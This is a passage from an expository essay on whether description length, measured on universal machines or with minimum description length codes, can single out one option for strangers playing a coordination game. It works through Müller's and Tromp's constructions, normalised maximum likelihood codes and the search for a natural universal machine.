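An example from Müller shows how badly the stronger statement fails. In it, s is the string produced by a million tosses of a fair coin. On U_nice, a universal machine we would consider natural, s almost certainly has no short program, so its description length is about a million bits. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, U_bad runs U_nice on the remaining bits. U_bad is also universal, because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added in front. But on U_bad, s has a one-bit description, and its Solomonoff probability is more than 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice.

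The example is consistent with the theorem, but the constant for this pair of machines is enormous. U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad, because the prefix has to contain s. Müller concedes that U_bad looks unnatural, but algorithmic information theory offers no obvious way to distinguish it from a better choice. He suggested that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, but proved that this idea does not remove the dependence on the machine.

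Kolmogorov wrote that the theorem was for quantities of information so large that the constant is negligible, and that it is meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100. A list of four levers or ten numbers is much closer in length to 0110 than to the long texts he had in mind.

The players also act on what they measure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much this matters for AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a prior like Solomonoff's. Invariance theorems exist for description length and for prediction, but none is known for AIXI, and the paper describes universal machines that make it misbehave drastically. In a coordination game, a much smaller difference between machines can cause failure. If two options are one bit apart on one player's machine, a two-bit difference on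 the other's is enough to reverse their order and make the players lose.

### A universal machine for every ranking

Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that if one string has a shorter description than another, one can always build a universal machine that reverses their order. The construction below does this for a whole list. Given any universal machine U and any ranking of n options, it produces a universal machine V on which description lengths follow that ranking.

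Number the options from 1 to n in the order wanted. When V reads a 0, then i − 1 ones, then another 0, it prints option i. When its input starts with n + 1 ones, it runs U on the rest. All other inputs produce nothing. For example, suppose the options are again 1000, 1013 and 997, and somebody wants 997 to be simplest, then 1013, then 1000.

| What V reads | Length in bits | What V prints |
|---|---|---|
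| 00 | 2 | 997 |
| 010 | 3 | 1013 |
| 0110 | 4 | 1000 |
| 1111, then a program for U | 4 more than on U | Whatever U prints |

None of these programs is the beginning of another, so they form a prefix code. V is universal because it imitates U after reading n + 1 ones. Option i has a program of i + 1 bits. Any program that uses U has at least n + 2 bits, since U's own programs have at least one. The description length of option i on V is therefore exactly i + 1, so sorting the options by description length gives the chosen order.

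Players who compare Solomonoff probabilities instead of shortest descriptions get the same order. Option i receives 2^(−(i+1)) from its own program and less than 2^(−(n+1)) from all the programs that go through U. The contributions from their own programs put option i ahead of option i+1 by 2^(−(i+2)), which is at least 2^(−(n+1)), so the contributions from U are too small to reverse the order.

Every one of the n! possible rankings of n options is thus the simplicity ranking of some universal machine. Everything else takes n + 1 more bits on V than on U, or 11 more with ten options. A designer who only wants a particular option to rank first can add fewer bits by copying Müller's machine, where a 0 prints the favoured option, a 1 leads to U, and everything else takes one extra bit.

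She could even avoid that bit by swapping the outputs of two options on U and leaving all other programs unchanged. Müller interprets this swap as renaming the objects that the strings describe. It is the same relabelling as in the previous section, now applied to the machine.

These machines can't be ruled out of the game as contrived in the way U_bad can, because U_bad has a million random bits built into it. Müller judges how natural a machine is by the length of the program another machine needs to imitate it, and by that test a machine that ranks a short list differently is only slightly odd.

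If U already has the list, as the players do, the prefix that makes it imitate V consists of fixed instructions for the construction and a number that specifies one of the n! rankings. The number takes about log₂(n!) bits, or about log₂ n bits if the designer only wants to promote one option.

| Options | Bits to specify a complete ranking | Bits to specify a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2 |
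| 10 | 21.8 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 44.3 | 4 |

The fixed instructions also take some bits, perhaps a few hundred on a machine like Tromp's, because they have to include a way of running U. But they are the same for every ranking. With ten options, there are ten machines that each promote a single option. All ten are equally easy for U to imitate, and nine of them promote an option other than the simplest one on U. If a player considers such machines at all, the length of the translation gives her no reason to expect her partner to have the one that promotes the simplest option on U.

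### How large a margin would be enough

The players only need the same option to have the shortest description on both machines, even if the description lengths themselves differ. The invariance theorem guarantees this if, on one machine, that option's description is shorter than every other option's by a large enough margin.

Let x* be the simplest option on U, and let m be its margin there. For every other option y on the list, K_U(y) ≥ K_U(x*) + m. The theorem limits how much longer x* can get on V and how much shorter y can get:

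K_V(x*) ≤ K_U(x*) + t(V, U)

K_V(y) ≥ K_U(y) − t(U, V) ≥ K_U(x*) + m − t(U, V).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_V(y) − K_V(x*) ≥ m − t(U, V) − t(V, U).

If m is greater than t(U, V) + t(V, U), the right-hand side is positive, so x* is also the simplest option on V. For example, if U needs 300 bits to imitate V and V needs 200 to imitate U, a margin of 501 bits is enough.

By the same condition, if another option comes first on V, the two translation constants must add up to at least m. A margin of a million bits would therefore protect x* from every machine except those that are very hard to translate, which a defender of simplicity could reasonably ignore, but a margin of three bits would give it hardly any protection.

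Suppose first that the players give their machines the list A as input, so that they measure the conditional description length K_U(x | A). The rule "take item number i" can then produce any of the n options, so each option has a description length of at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant c. The margin cannot be larger than that. With ten options, log₂ n is about 3.3 bits.

The first two items on the list give a bound that does not grow with n. At least one of them is not the simplest option, and its description is no longer than the program that selects it, "take the first" or "take the second". The runner-up's description is therefore no longer than the longer of these two short programs. The margin cannot exceed that length either, so the guarantee would need both translation constants to be very small.

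The players could instead ignore the list and measure each name on its own by K_U(x), which is how most people would understand premise (1). The margin then has no such ceiling. If the options are the number 1 and Müller's million random bits, the margin is close to a million bits on any machine like U_nice. But a large margin then requires one option to be simple and all the others to be complicated. Heads and tails, a row of levers and the squares of a grid don't qualify. Neither does the game in which two strangers may write any positive whole number, because there are always other small numbers that are nearly as simple.

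### Natural languages and short interpreters

The main reply is that nobody measures simplicity on a machine built to favour 997. Two players who use languages they find natural may have short interpreters for each other's language, and the constant would then be small in practice. In the original version of this reply, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant without explicit arbitrariness, but he supposed that the estimates from different "reasonable" choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be almost uniquely defined.

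This is convincing for a long novel. Experiments at Moscow State University, in which people guessed how literary texts continue, gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. *War and Peace* has roughly three million characters, so describing it takes roughly three million bits, and a discrepancy of 300 bits would be one part in ten thousand. For a given list of ten options, the same discrepancy is about ninety times the 3.3 bits needed to specify one of them.

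Marcus Hutter turned the idea into an explicit *short compiler assumption* in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He assumes that if two natural formal systems can compute the same things, a single short program on one can interpret all the programs of the other. The assumption would be false without the word "natural", because no machine has a short interpreter on every other universal machine. For any universal machine U, we can define another that ignores programs that don't start with a thousand ones and otherwise runs U on the rest. This machine is also universal, but imitating U on it takes a thousand bits. Hutter's assumption therefore needs an account of which systems are natural, and even with one, "short" could mean ten bits or ten thousand.

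Programmers have written some of these interpreters, so we don't have to guess how long they are. Theorists usually leave the constant unspecified, but *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* describes a branch of the subject that studies particular universal machines and proves theorems with actual numbers. Before that paper, only two explicit universal machines whose programs form a prefix code had appeared, both by Chaitin. The paper added several very small ones.

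Tromp designed binary lambda calculus for the same purpose. His universal machine, which can run any program in the language, takes 232 bits to write in the language itself. A version that reads bytes instead of single bits takes 355 bits. In this byte version, he also wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight one-character commands. He leaves the reverse, a binary lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, as an exercise "for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents a binary lambda calculus interpreter for x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs. It is a complete Linux program of 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits.

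| Machine that does the imitating | Machine or language it imitates | Length of the interpreter in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Binary lambda calculus, byte version | Brainfuck | 829 |
| x86-64 processor running Linux | Binary lambda calculus | 3,064 |

These programs show that the short compiler assumption is reasonable for some very different languages. Their lengths are upper limits on the translation constants, because shorter interpreters may exist. The 232 bits measure how compact the language is rather than a required overhead, since a machine can imitate itself with no prefix. Kolmogorov's estimate of hundreds of bits was about right for the minimal languages and somewhat low for the real processor.

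In a small game where the machine has the list of options as input, the margin between the simplest option and the runner-up is at most 16 bits in Tromp's encoding. A program for "take the first item" is 15 bits long and one for "take the second" is 20, so the runner-up needs at most 20 bits. The shortest program of any kind is 4 bits long, so the simplest option needs at least 4. This bound holds for a list of any length, and the Brainfuck interpreter alone is more than fifty times as long as the margin it allows. An option's place on the list can also matter more than anything about the option itself, because each further place adds about five bits to a program that selects by position.

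The differences are just as small if the players measure only the names of the numbers. Tromp proves that a number takes at most 139 bits more than its length in a standard code, in which 1 takes two bits and 2 and 3 take four each. The upper limits are therefore 141 bits for 1 and 143 bits each for 2 and 3. The true description lengths may be lower and in a different order. But we can't use the theorem to determine whether another language would put 1 first, because a translation constant of 829 bits is more than five times as large as the descriptions. Any two lengths below 829 bits already differ by less than 829 bits, so the theorem adds nothing for numbers this small. Delahaye and Zenil make the same complaint about strings that are shorter than the program implementing the language.

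The best point in favour of the reply, though, is that the size of an interpreter exaggerates the disagreement between two languages, because much of the overhead may fall equally on all the options. The machine that ignores any input that doesn't start with a thousand ones makes each description exactly a thousand bits longer, so it has a large translation constant but the same ranking as U. Tromp's limits behave similarly. If the program has to print a number as a string of bits, instead of as the function that represents it in the lambda calculus, the allowance rises from 139 bits to 338. The extra 199 bits are the same for every number, so the differences between the limits don't change.

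Only the uneven part of the overhead matters. Let d(x) = K_V(x) − K_U(x) be the extra length of x on V. Then x* remains simplest on V exactly when, for every other option y,

K_U(y) − K_U(x*) > d(x*) − d(y).

Two natural languages could have an 800-bit interpreter between them and still agree about a short list if d is nearly the same for all the options on it. The margin condition is sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

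No theorem guarantees that d will be so even, and for simple options there is some reason to doubt it. An interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program, but nobody would use an 800-bit interpreter to print the number 1. A short program written directly in the machine's own language would do, and its length would depend on what that language happens to make easy. In the lambda calculus, for example, the bits 0 and 1 both have to be functions, and the choice of functions is a convention. Tromp represents 0 by the function that returns the first of two arguments and 1 by the function that returns the second. In his encoding, these take 7 bits and 6 bits, so 1 is simpler. The translation that *turing complete vs turing universal* calls standard instead uses the functions for the numbers zero and one, which take 6 bits and 11 bits in the same encoding, so 0 is simpler.

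Both conventions are natural, and they belong to the same language, so no interpreter for another language is needed. If two players had to choose between 0 and 1, and each picked the shorter function under a different one of these conventions, they would be certain to mismatch, whereas tossing fair coins would give them an even chance of matching.

The theorem does help with a list like 1000 and two patternless thousand-digit numbers. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so each long number takes roughly 3,300 bits on a natural machine. Tromp's limit for 1000 is 157 bits, which leaves a margin of more than 3,100 bits. The Brainfuck interpreter uses up 829 of these. If somebody can write the missing interpreter in fewer than about 2,300 bits, 1000 is certain to be the simplest option in both languages. For a player whose machine is an x86-64 processor, the 3,064-bit interpreter uses up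 nearly the whole margin by itself, so the guarantee would need much longer numbers. The guarantee also depends on the players agreeing to measure the names alone. If they give their machines the list as input, each long number takes at most 25 bits, and the margin of 3,100 bits is gone.

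## Minimum description length as a computable substitute

Players who share a reference machine still have to find the shortest descriptions, and premise (4) of the argument from simplicity assumes that they can. No program computes K_U for every input, so real players must either estimate it or use a quantity they can compute. The minimum description length principle, a method from statistics, provides such a quantity.

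### Estimates that depend on patience

The proof from Berry's paradox that K_U is uncomputable uses a program that searches for a number whose complexity exceeds B bits, and the program itself must be shorter than B bits. Bédard shows that such a B always exists, because B takes only about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. If the rest of the program takes 1,000 bits, for example, B can be 1,024, since the whole program then has 1,000 + 20 + 1 = 1,021 bits.

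The proof rules out a general method, but a correct table of description lengths for ten particular options still exists. To prove that x* is simplest, a player needs a short program for x* and a proof that no program of that length or less prints another option. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits such proofs. A sound system of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a description length above a certain threshold, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems. In Bédard's illustration, if the standard axioms of set theory had a complexity of 5,000 bits, most strings of 6,000 bits would have description lengths above 5,000, but the axioms would not prove this for any of them. Small numbers have much shorter descriptions, but a proof would still have to deal with every shorter program, including those that run for a very long time.

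In practice a player stops searching at some point, and her ranking can depend on when. Suppose that these are the shortest programs for two options on the shared machine:

| Length in bits | Steps before the program stops | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1013 |
| 6 | 16 | 997 |
| 8 | 16 | 1013 |

Suppose one player runs every program for a thousand steps. The shortest programs she finds are six bits long for 997 and eight bits long for 1013, so she picks 997. Her partner runs every program for two million steps, finds the five-bit program for 1013, and picks 1013. They used the same machine and the same rule, but they lose because their different step limits led them to different numbers.

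They could avoid this by sharing a time limit, since description length within a fixed number of steps is computable. But strangers have no obvious limit to share. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that instead adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. The three programs then score 5 + 20 = 25, 6 + 4 = 10 and 8 + 4 = 12, and 997 comes first. This measure is computable because a player who has found a program with a score of 10 can abandon any five-bit program after 32 steps, when its score reaches 10. It removes the disagreement about how long to wait, but it still depends on the reference machine, and now also on what counts as a step on that machine.

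Sterkenburg presents an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method of prediction, and so no computable substitute for Solomonoff's prior, can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. Someone therefore has to choose which patterns the substitute will cover.

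### Two-part codes

Jorma Rissanen introduced the *minimum description length principle*, or MDL, in 1978. Under MDL, the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives two reasons against measuring descriptions on a universal machine. Nobody can compute the shortest program, and with small samples the result may depend on arbitrary details of a programming language's syntax. These are the difficulties with premises (4) and (2). MDL uses less expressive languages, in which one can always compute the length of the shortest description, but some regular data will look random.

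The original version of MDL uses a *two-part code*. To describe data D, one first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data with its help. The best hypothesis minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where each L is a length in bits. When someone fits a curve to points on a graph, for example, a wigglier curve takes more bits to describe but leaves smaller errors to list.

The second term has a natural definition. If H gives the data probability P(D | H), then L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H), the code length that is shortest on average if H is true. Grünwald finds no similarly natural definition for the first term, because the same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another.

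Suppose a player has watched her partner pull the left lever every time. She considers two hypotheses, "always Left" and "a fair coin decides". Code A uses 10 bits to describe the first and 1 bit to describe the second, while code B uses 1 bit for each.

| Pulls seen, all Left | Code A: always Left | Code A: fair coin | Code B: always Left | Code B: fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
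| 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 21 | 1 | 21 |

After five pulls the two codes select different hypotheses, and after twenty both select "always Left". Grünwald reports that this is typical. For a wide variety of hypotheses, any code that stays fixed as the sample grows eventually selects the true hypothesis if it is among the candidates. But strangers who play once have no data (the top row), so their total is just L(H), which depends on an arbitrary choice of code.

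The statistician Andrew Barron suggested in 1985 that L(H) could be the length of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's probabilities. With that definition, L(H) would again depend on the choice of universal machine and be uncomputable.

### The code with the smallest worst-case regret

Rissanen's later work, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, uses one code for a whole class of hypotheses instead of describing individual ones. The *regret* of a code on some data is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the hypothesis in the class that fits those data best. If the class has more than one member, no code has zero regret on all possible data, because the probabilities corresponding to its code lengths would add up to more than 1.

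The *normalised maximum likelihood* code, or NML, deals with this by scaling the probabilities down. For each possible outcome x, it takes the highest probability that any hypothesis in the class gives to x, and divides by the sum of these maxima:

P_NML(x) = max_H P(x | H) / Σ_y max_H P(y | H).

For example, suppose the outcome is which of two levers, Left or Right, the partner pulls. One hypothesis gives Left a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4. The maximum probabilities are 0.9 for Left and 0.6 for Right. NML divides each by their sum, 1.5, which gives Left 0.6 and Right 0.4. Its regret is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, for either outcome.

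Shtarkov proved in 1987 that NML is the only code with the smallest possible worst-case regret, provided the sum is finite. This is because NML has the same regret on every outcome, and any other code must give at least one outcome a lower probability than NML does, so its regret on that outcome is higher.

NML is therefore the strongest candidate for a non-arbitrary code, because once the class is fixed, the user has nothing left to choose. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out, the complexity that NML assigns to a class depends only on which distributions are in it, not on a prior or on how one writes them down. Players who name the same hypotheses differently would therefore get the same code lengths.

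That complexity is the logarithm of the sum in the formula, and it measures how many different patterns the class can fit. In Grünwald's example from psychophysics, Stevens' law and Fechner's law both relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels, and each has two adjustable parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated small samples from Fechner's law, and Stevens' law fitted them better than Fechner's law did in 67 per cent of trials. NML assigns Stevens' law a higher complexity because it is more flexible, a difference that counting parameters would miss.

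### Ten levers at 3.32 bits each

Suppose the class now contains ten hypotheses, "the partner pulls lever 1" to "the partner pulls lever 10". For each lever, one hypothesis gives it probability 1, so the ten maximum probabilities add up to 10. NML therefore gives each lever a probability of 1/10 and a code length of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so all ten levers tie for simplest.

The tie follows from minimising worst-case regret, the property that makes the code non-arbitrary. If a designer gives lever 3 a one-bit description, the other nine levers must share the remaining half of the probability. If they share it equally, each takes log₂ 18, or 4.17 bits, and the worst-case regret rises from 3.32 bits to 4.17. In general, a code can shorten one lever's description below 3.32 bits only by lengthening another's above it. Minimising the worst case therefore rules out any preference among the levers,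 including the one the players need to coordinate. If they choose at random with the NML probabilities, they match one time in ten, like any players who ignore labels.

Making the hypotheses less certain does not help. Suppose each hypothesis gives its own lever a probability of 0.91 and every other lever 0.01. The maxima now add up to 9.1, and the complexity falls to 3.19 bits because the hypotheses are slightly harder to tell apart, but NML still gives each lever a probability of 1/10. More generally, if swapping two levers leaves the class unchanged, it also leaves the maxima unchanged, so NML must give both levers the same probability.

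MDL gives the players no way to choose a lever by its codeword. A fixed-length code could number the levers from 0000 to 1001, and both players could pull the lever numbered 0000. But Grünwald notes that there is one such code for each ordering of the options, which makes 3,628,800 codes for ten levers. These codes all have the same lengths, and MDL uses only the lengths, so it can't choose between them. Players who had already agreed on an ordering could pull the first lever without using a code.

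MDL gives the players description lengths they can compute and, once they share a model class, a principled way to measure them. But they can no longer rely on premise (3), that one option is uniquely shortest.

### Putting a preference back in

A class with more structure can break the tie. Suppose five levers stand in a row and the players may be facing each other, so that one player's left is the other's right. The levers then fall into three groups: the middle one, the two beside it and the two at the ends. A code that assigns equal probability to each group, and then to each lever within a group, gives the middle lever log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and every other lever 2.58. Both players can work out without common labels that the middle lever's code is one bit shorter than the others.

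This preference comes partly from the row and partly from the decision to describe the group first. A code that treated the five levers as separate hypotheses would give each one 2.32 bits. Describing the group first does not always help players match. In Hosni's table of five rows, three rows are each alone in their group and the other two form a pair. Encoding the group first gives each lone row 2 bits and each row of the pair 3. Players who choose at random among the three rows with the shortest codes match a third of the time, while players who follow Hosni's procedure match half the time.

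Without a row or some other shared structure, the grouping is arbitrary. A designer can put lever 7 in a group of its own and the other nine in a second group. Lever 7 then takes 1 bit to specify and each of the others takes 4.17, but the designer could do the same for any other lever.

Grünwald acknowledges a similar problem in statistics. In one class of models for sequences of 0s and 1s, the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. Statisticians usually treat a biased coin, which ignores the previous symbol, as the simplest special case. They could instead start with the case where the chance of repeating the previous symbol is the same after a 0 as after a 1. Grünwald prefers the biased coin, partly because it is easier to interpret, but he accepts that different ways of dividing the class may be equally justified and lead to different conclusions from small samples. The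 second case also becomes a biased coin if one records "same" or "different" instead of 0 or 1, a choice much like that between calling the levers Left and Right and calling them Leght and Rift.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) also describes a general form of NML that multiplies each hypothesis's probability by a weight, called its *luckiness*, before taking the maximum. For the ten levers, each lever's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. If lever 3 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, lever 3 takes 2.46 bits and the others take 3.46 each. Suitable weights can produce any ranking of the levers, just as a suitable universal machine can. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) describes constant weights as implying "zero subjectivity" and treats unequal weights as expressing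 the user's own views.

Choosing a class is also a choice of weights. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) treats restricting the class as a special case of luckiness, with weight 1 for hypotheses inside the restriction and 0 for those outside. A player who considers only lever 3 encodes it in zero bits and has no tie to break. NML is therefore unique only relative to a class, so the players can benefit from that uniqueness only if they already share a class.

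In the game where two strangers write any positive whole number, the maxima add up to infinity, so plain NML does not exist and no code can weight all the numbers equally. Grünwald usually gives the number k a code length of 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so 1 takes one bit and 2 takes three. The shortest code therefore belongs to 1, the answer that two-fifths of Schelling's respondents gave. But Grünwald says he could equally have chosen a code that treats all the numbers up to some large M alike and favours them over larger ones. With M = 1,000, the players would face a thousand-way tie. He aims to treat the numbers as equally as possible, which gives him no reason to prefer the code that makes 1 stand out.

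### A method for learning from data

A defender of MDL can reply that Rissanen designed it for learning from data, which is a different task from choosing between symmetric options. Grünwald presents the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, and denies that it rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. If there are no data and nothing distinguishes ten hypotheses, a method of inference should rank them equally.

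MDL does much better once there is something to learn. Suppose each of the ten hypotheses gives its own lever a probability of 0.91 and every other lever 0.01. If the partner pulls lever 7 once, the hypothesis for lever 7 gains log₂ 91, or about 6.5 bits, on each of the others. This outweighs the one-bit advantage that unequal weights gave to lever 3.

This explains why Grünwald can call the arbitrariness left in refined MDL "of an infinitely milder sort" than that of an unrestricted two-part code. A one-bit preference soon stops mattering to a statistician as data accumulate, but it decides which lever strangers pull when they play only once and get no data to correct it.

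The theory of codes also assumes that the sender and receiver meet before any message is sent. Grünwald explains that they use this meeting to agree on the set of possible messages and on a code. The strangers never meet, and if they could, they would agree on a lever instead.

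## Whether one universal machine can be singled out

If one universal machine stood out, strangers who cannot meet might still arrive at it by reasoning. Choosing a reference machine would then itself be a coordination game with infinitely many options. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) considers the formal identification of "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. A modest goal is to find a class of machines with several favourable properties, while the "grander vision" is to find the single best one.

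The players don't need to choose the same machine, since they win whenever their machines rank the same option first. If there are ten options, and we ignore ties, the universal machines fall into ten groups according to which option they rank first. No group is empty, because every ranking of a short list is the simplicity ranking of some universal machine. Choosing a machine is therefore an indirect way of choosing an option, and it helps only if some machine stands out more than the options do.

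### The smallest machine

An obvious candidate is the smallest universal machine. Size is easiest to define for a *Turing machine*, which moves along a tape of cells and follows a table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's internal *state* and the *symbol* in the current cell, and specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how few states and symbols a universal Turing machine needs. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) lists the machines found since. The smallest have 15 states and 2 symbols, 9 and 3, 6 and 4, 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 9, and 2 and 18.

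Each of these seven machines has more states than the next but fewer symbols, so players need a way to weigh states against symbols. If they multiply the two numbers, the machine with 6 states and 4 symbols ties with the one with 4 states and 6 symbols, at 24. Yurii Rogozhin's machine with 4 states and 6 symbols had the lowest product on its own until Neary and Woods published the other in 2009. Nobody has proved that 24 is the minimum, because the impossibility proofs only cover much smaller machines, such as those with 3 states and 2 symbols. Players who choose the smallest known machine could therefore pick different ones if they looked it up at different times.

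The answer also depends on what counts as universal. Some machines need a tape that already carries an endlessly repeating pattern on one or both sides of the input. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) presents the smallest known machines with patterns on both sides. A stricter definition could require the machine to be reversible, so that every configuration has at most one predecessor. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026) presents nine new universal reversible machines and proves that no reversible machine with two states or fewer is universal.

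| Requirement | Smallest known, by states × symbols | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tape around the input | 4 × 6 and 6 × 4 | 24 |
| Repeating pattern allowed on one side | 4 × 5 and 5 × 4 | 20 |
| Repeating patterns allowed on both sides | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| Reversible | 10 × 7 | 70 |

The 4 × 5 and 5 × 4 machines tie at 20, but counting the rules in their tables breaks the tie, because the first has 17 and the second has 18. Other counts create new ties. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) measures a universal machine by the number of matrices it contributes to a proof. By that measure, a machine with 7 states and 3 symbols ties at 53 with one that has 15 states and 2 symbols, although multiplying states by symbols gives 21 and 30. A machine with four tapes can be universal with only one state and two symbols. Neary and Woods warn that nobody can claim to have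 found the smallest universal program without a clear definition of the model and a matching lower bound.

Even if there were a unique winner, players would still have to agree on how to write a program on the tape and how to read a number off it before they could measure description lengths. Swapping two symbols throughout the table also leaves the number of states and the number of rules unchanged. A machine with six symbols, one of them the blank, therefore has 120 versions that differ only in how the other five symbols are labeled.

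Measuring the whole machine in bits has a different problem, because the number of bits depends on the language the machine is written in. Tromp's universal machine, for example, is 232 bits long in his own language.

### Machines that other machines can imitate cheaply

Description length can measure machines as well as objects. The complexity of V on U is then the translation constant t(U, V), which Müller calls emulation complexity. A machine can imitate itself with the empty prefix, which has zero bits, but needs a prefix of at least one bit to imitate any other machine. Each universal machine is therefore the uniquely simplest machine by its own measure. If two people start with different machines and each chooses the simplest machine as measured on their own, both will keep the machines they have.

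Another option is to choose a machine that other machines can imitate with a short program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers also requiring the reference machine to have a short interpreter on the candidate, but objects that this still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

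We could avoid choosing one machine to judge the others by scoring each machine on how easily all the others imitate it, but the scores would then depend on which machines are included. With only U_nice and U_bad, Müller's machine with a million random bits built in, U_nice scores far higher, because U_bad can imitate U_nice with a single bit, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Suppose we add three machines that each print some number when they read a 0 and turn into U_bad when they read a 1. The table gives the probability that random bits make one machine imitate another, counting only the shortest prefix.

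| Machine that does the imitating | Chance of imitating U_nice | Chance of imitating U_bad |
|---|---|---|
| U_nice | not counted | almost 0 |
| U_bad | 1/2 | not counted |
| Each of the three new machines | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1.25 | 1.5 |

U_bad now wins. To justify giving the new machines less weight on the grounds that they are as contrived as U_bad, we would already need to know which machines are contrived, which is what the vote was meant to determine.

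### A random walk over universal machines

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tries to solve for all the weights at once. Suppose each universal machine U has a weight μ(U), and the weights add up to 1. They would give every string s a probability that no longer depends on a single machine:

P(s) = Σ μ(U) × P_U(s), summed over all universal machines U.

The weights should also be consistent, so that a machine has a large weight if machines with large weights often imitate it:

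μ(U) = Σ μ(V) × P_V(U), summed over all universal machines V,

where P_V(U) is the chance that V imitates U when it reads random bits. Search engines have ranked web pages by a similar rule, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

Müller turns the equation into a random walk. After a machine U reads one bit, it becomes another machine, which treats all further input as U would after that bit. If U is universal, at least one of the two machines it can become is universal too. The walk moves to that machine, or to either one with equal probability if both are universal. Every universal machine can imitate every other after some string of bits, so the walk can reach any universal machine from any other.

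From U_bad, for example, the walk always moves to U_nice, because a 0 leads to a machine that can only print one string. Getting back from U_nice takes a particular sequence of about a million bits. The walk should probably spend far more time at U_nice than at U_bad, and the hope was that these shares of time would converge in the long run. The limiting shares would form a *stationary distribution*, which would be the same wherever the walk started and would supply the weights.

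Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. He starts with any universal machine U and builds another, M₁, which reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If M₁ reads a block of only zeros, it passes the rest of its input to U. If it reads no such block, it prints one 1 for each complete block. M₂ is the machine that M₁ becomes after reading a first block that contains a 1, M₃ is the machine that M₂ becomes after another such block, and so on.

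All these machines are universal, because a block of zeros turns each of them into U. They are all different, because with no further input M₁ prints nothing, M₂ prints a single 1, M₃ prints two, and so on. From M_i, the next i bits are all zeros with probability 2^(−i), and otherwise the walk reaches M_(i+1). The walk is therefore less and less likely to leave the path as i grows.

| Current machine | Chance of reaching the next one | Chance that a walk from M₁ gets that far |
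|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| M₂ | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| M₃ | 7/8 | 0.328 |
| M₄ | 15/16 | 0.308 |
| M₅ | 31/32 | 0.298 |

The numbers in the last column decrease towards 0.2887, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of staying on the path forever and never returning. Because the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, one machine with this property is enough to make the long-run share of time spent at every machine, including U_nice, go to zero. The walk therefore supplies no weights. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps imitating slightly modified copies of itself.

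Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, one chooses a short string u and a universal machine U, and modifies every machine so that it resets to U whenever u appears in its input. If u has length l, the next l bits are u with probability at least 2^(−l) wherever the walk is, so the walk keeps returning to the modified version of U, which is enough for a stationary distribution to exist. But if u has two bits, the modified version of U gets at least a quarter of the total weight, so the result largely reflects the designer's choice of U.

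### Renaming what the machines print

Müller's next theorems give a deeper reason for the failure. Let σ be a computable one-to-one renaming of strings, and let σU be the machine that runs U and renames its output. If U turns into V after reading some bits, σU turns into σV after reading the same bits. Renaming the outputs therefore doesn't change which machines can imitate which, or the bits they must read to do so.

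Three results follow from this, and Müller numbers them 4.6 to 4.8.

- *Theorem 4.6.* Suppose a set of machines has a stationary distribution, and that renaming by σ or by its inverse never leads out of the set. Then U and σU have equal weights, and the strings s and σ(s) have equal probabilities. For example, if the set contains, for each of its machines, the one that prints every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, then 10111 and 01000 are equally probable.
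- *Theorem 4.7.* If the set allows enough renamings to turn every string into infinitely many others, it has no stationary distribution. Infinitely many strings would need the same positive probability, which is impossible for the same reason that no lottery gives every whole number the same chance. The set of all universal machines allows every renaming, so this is a second proof that the walk has no stationary distribution there.
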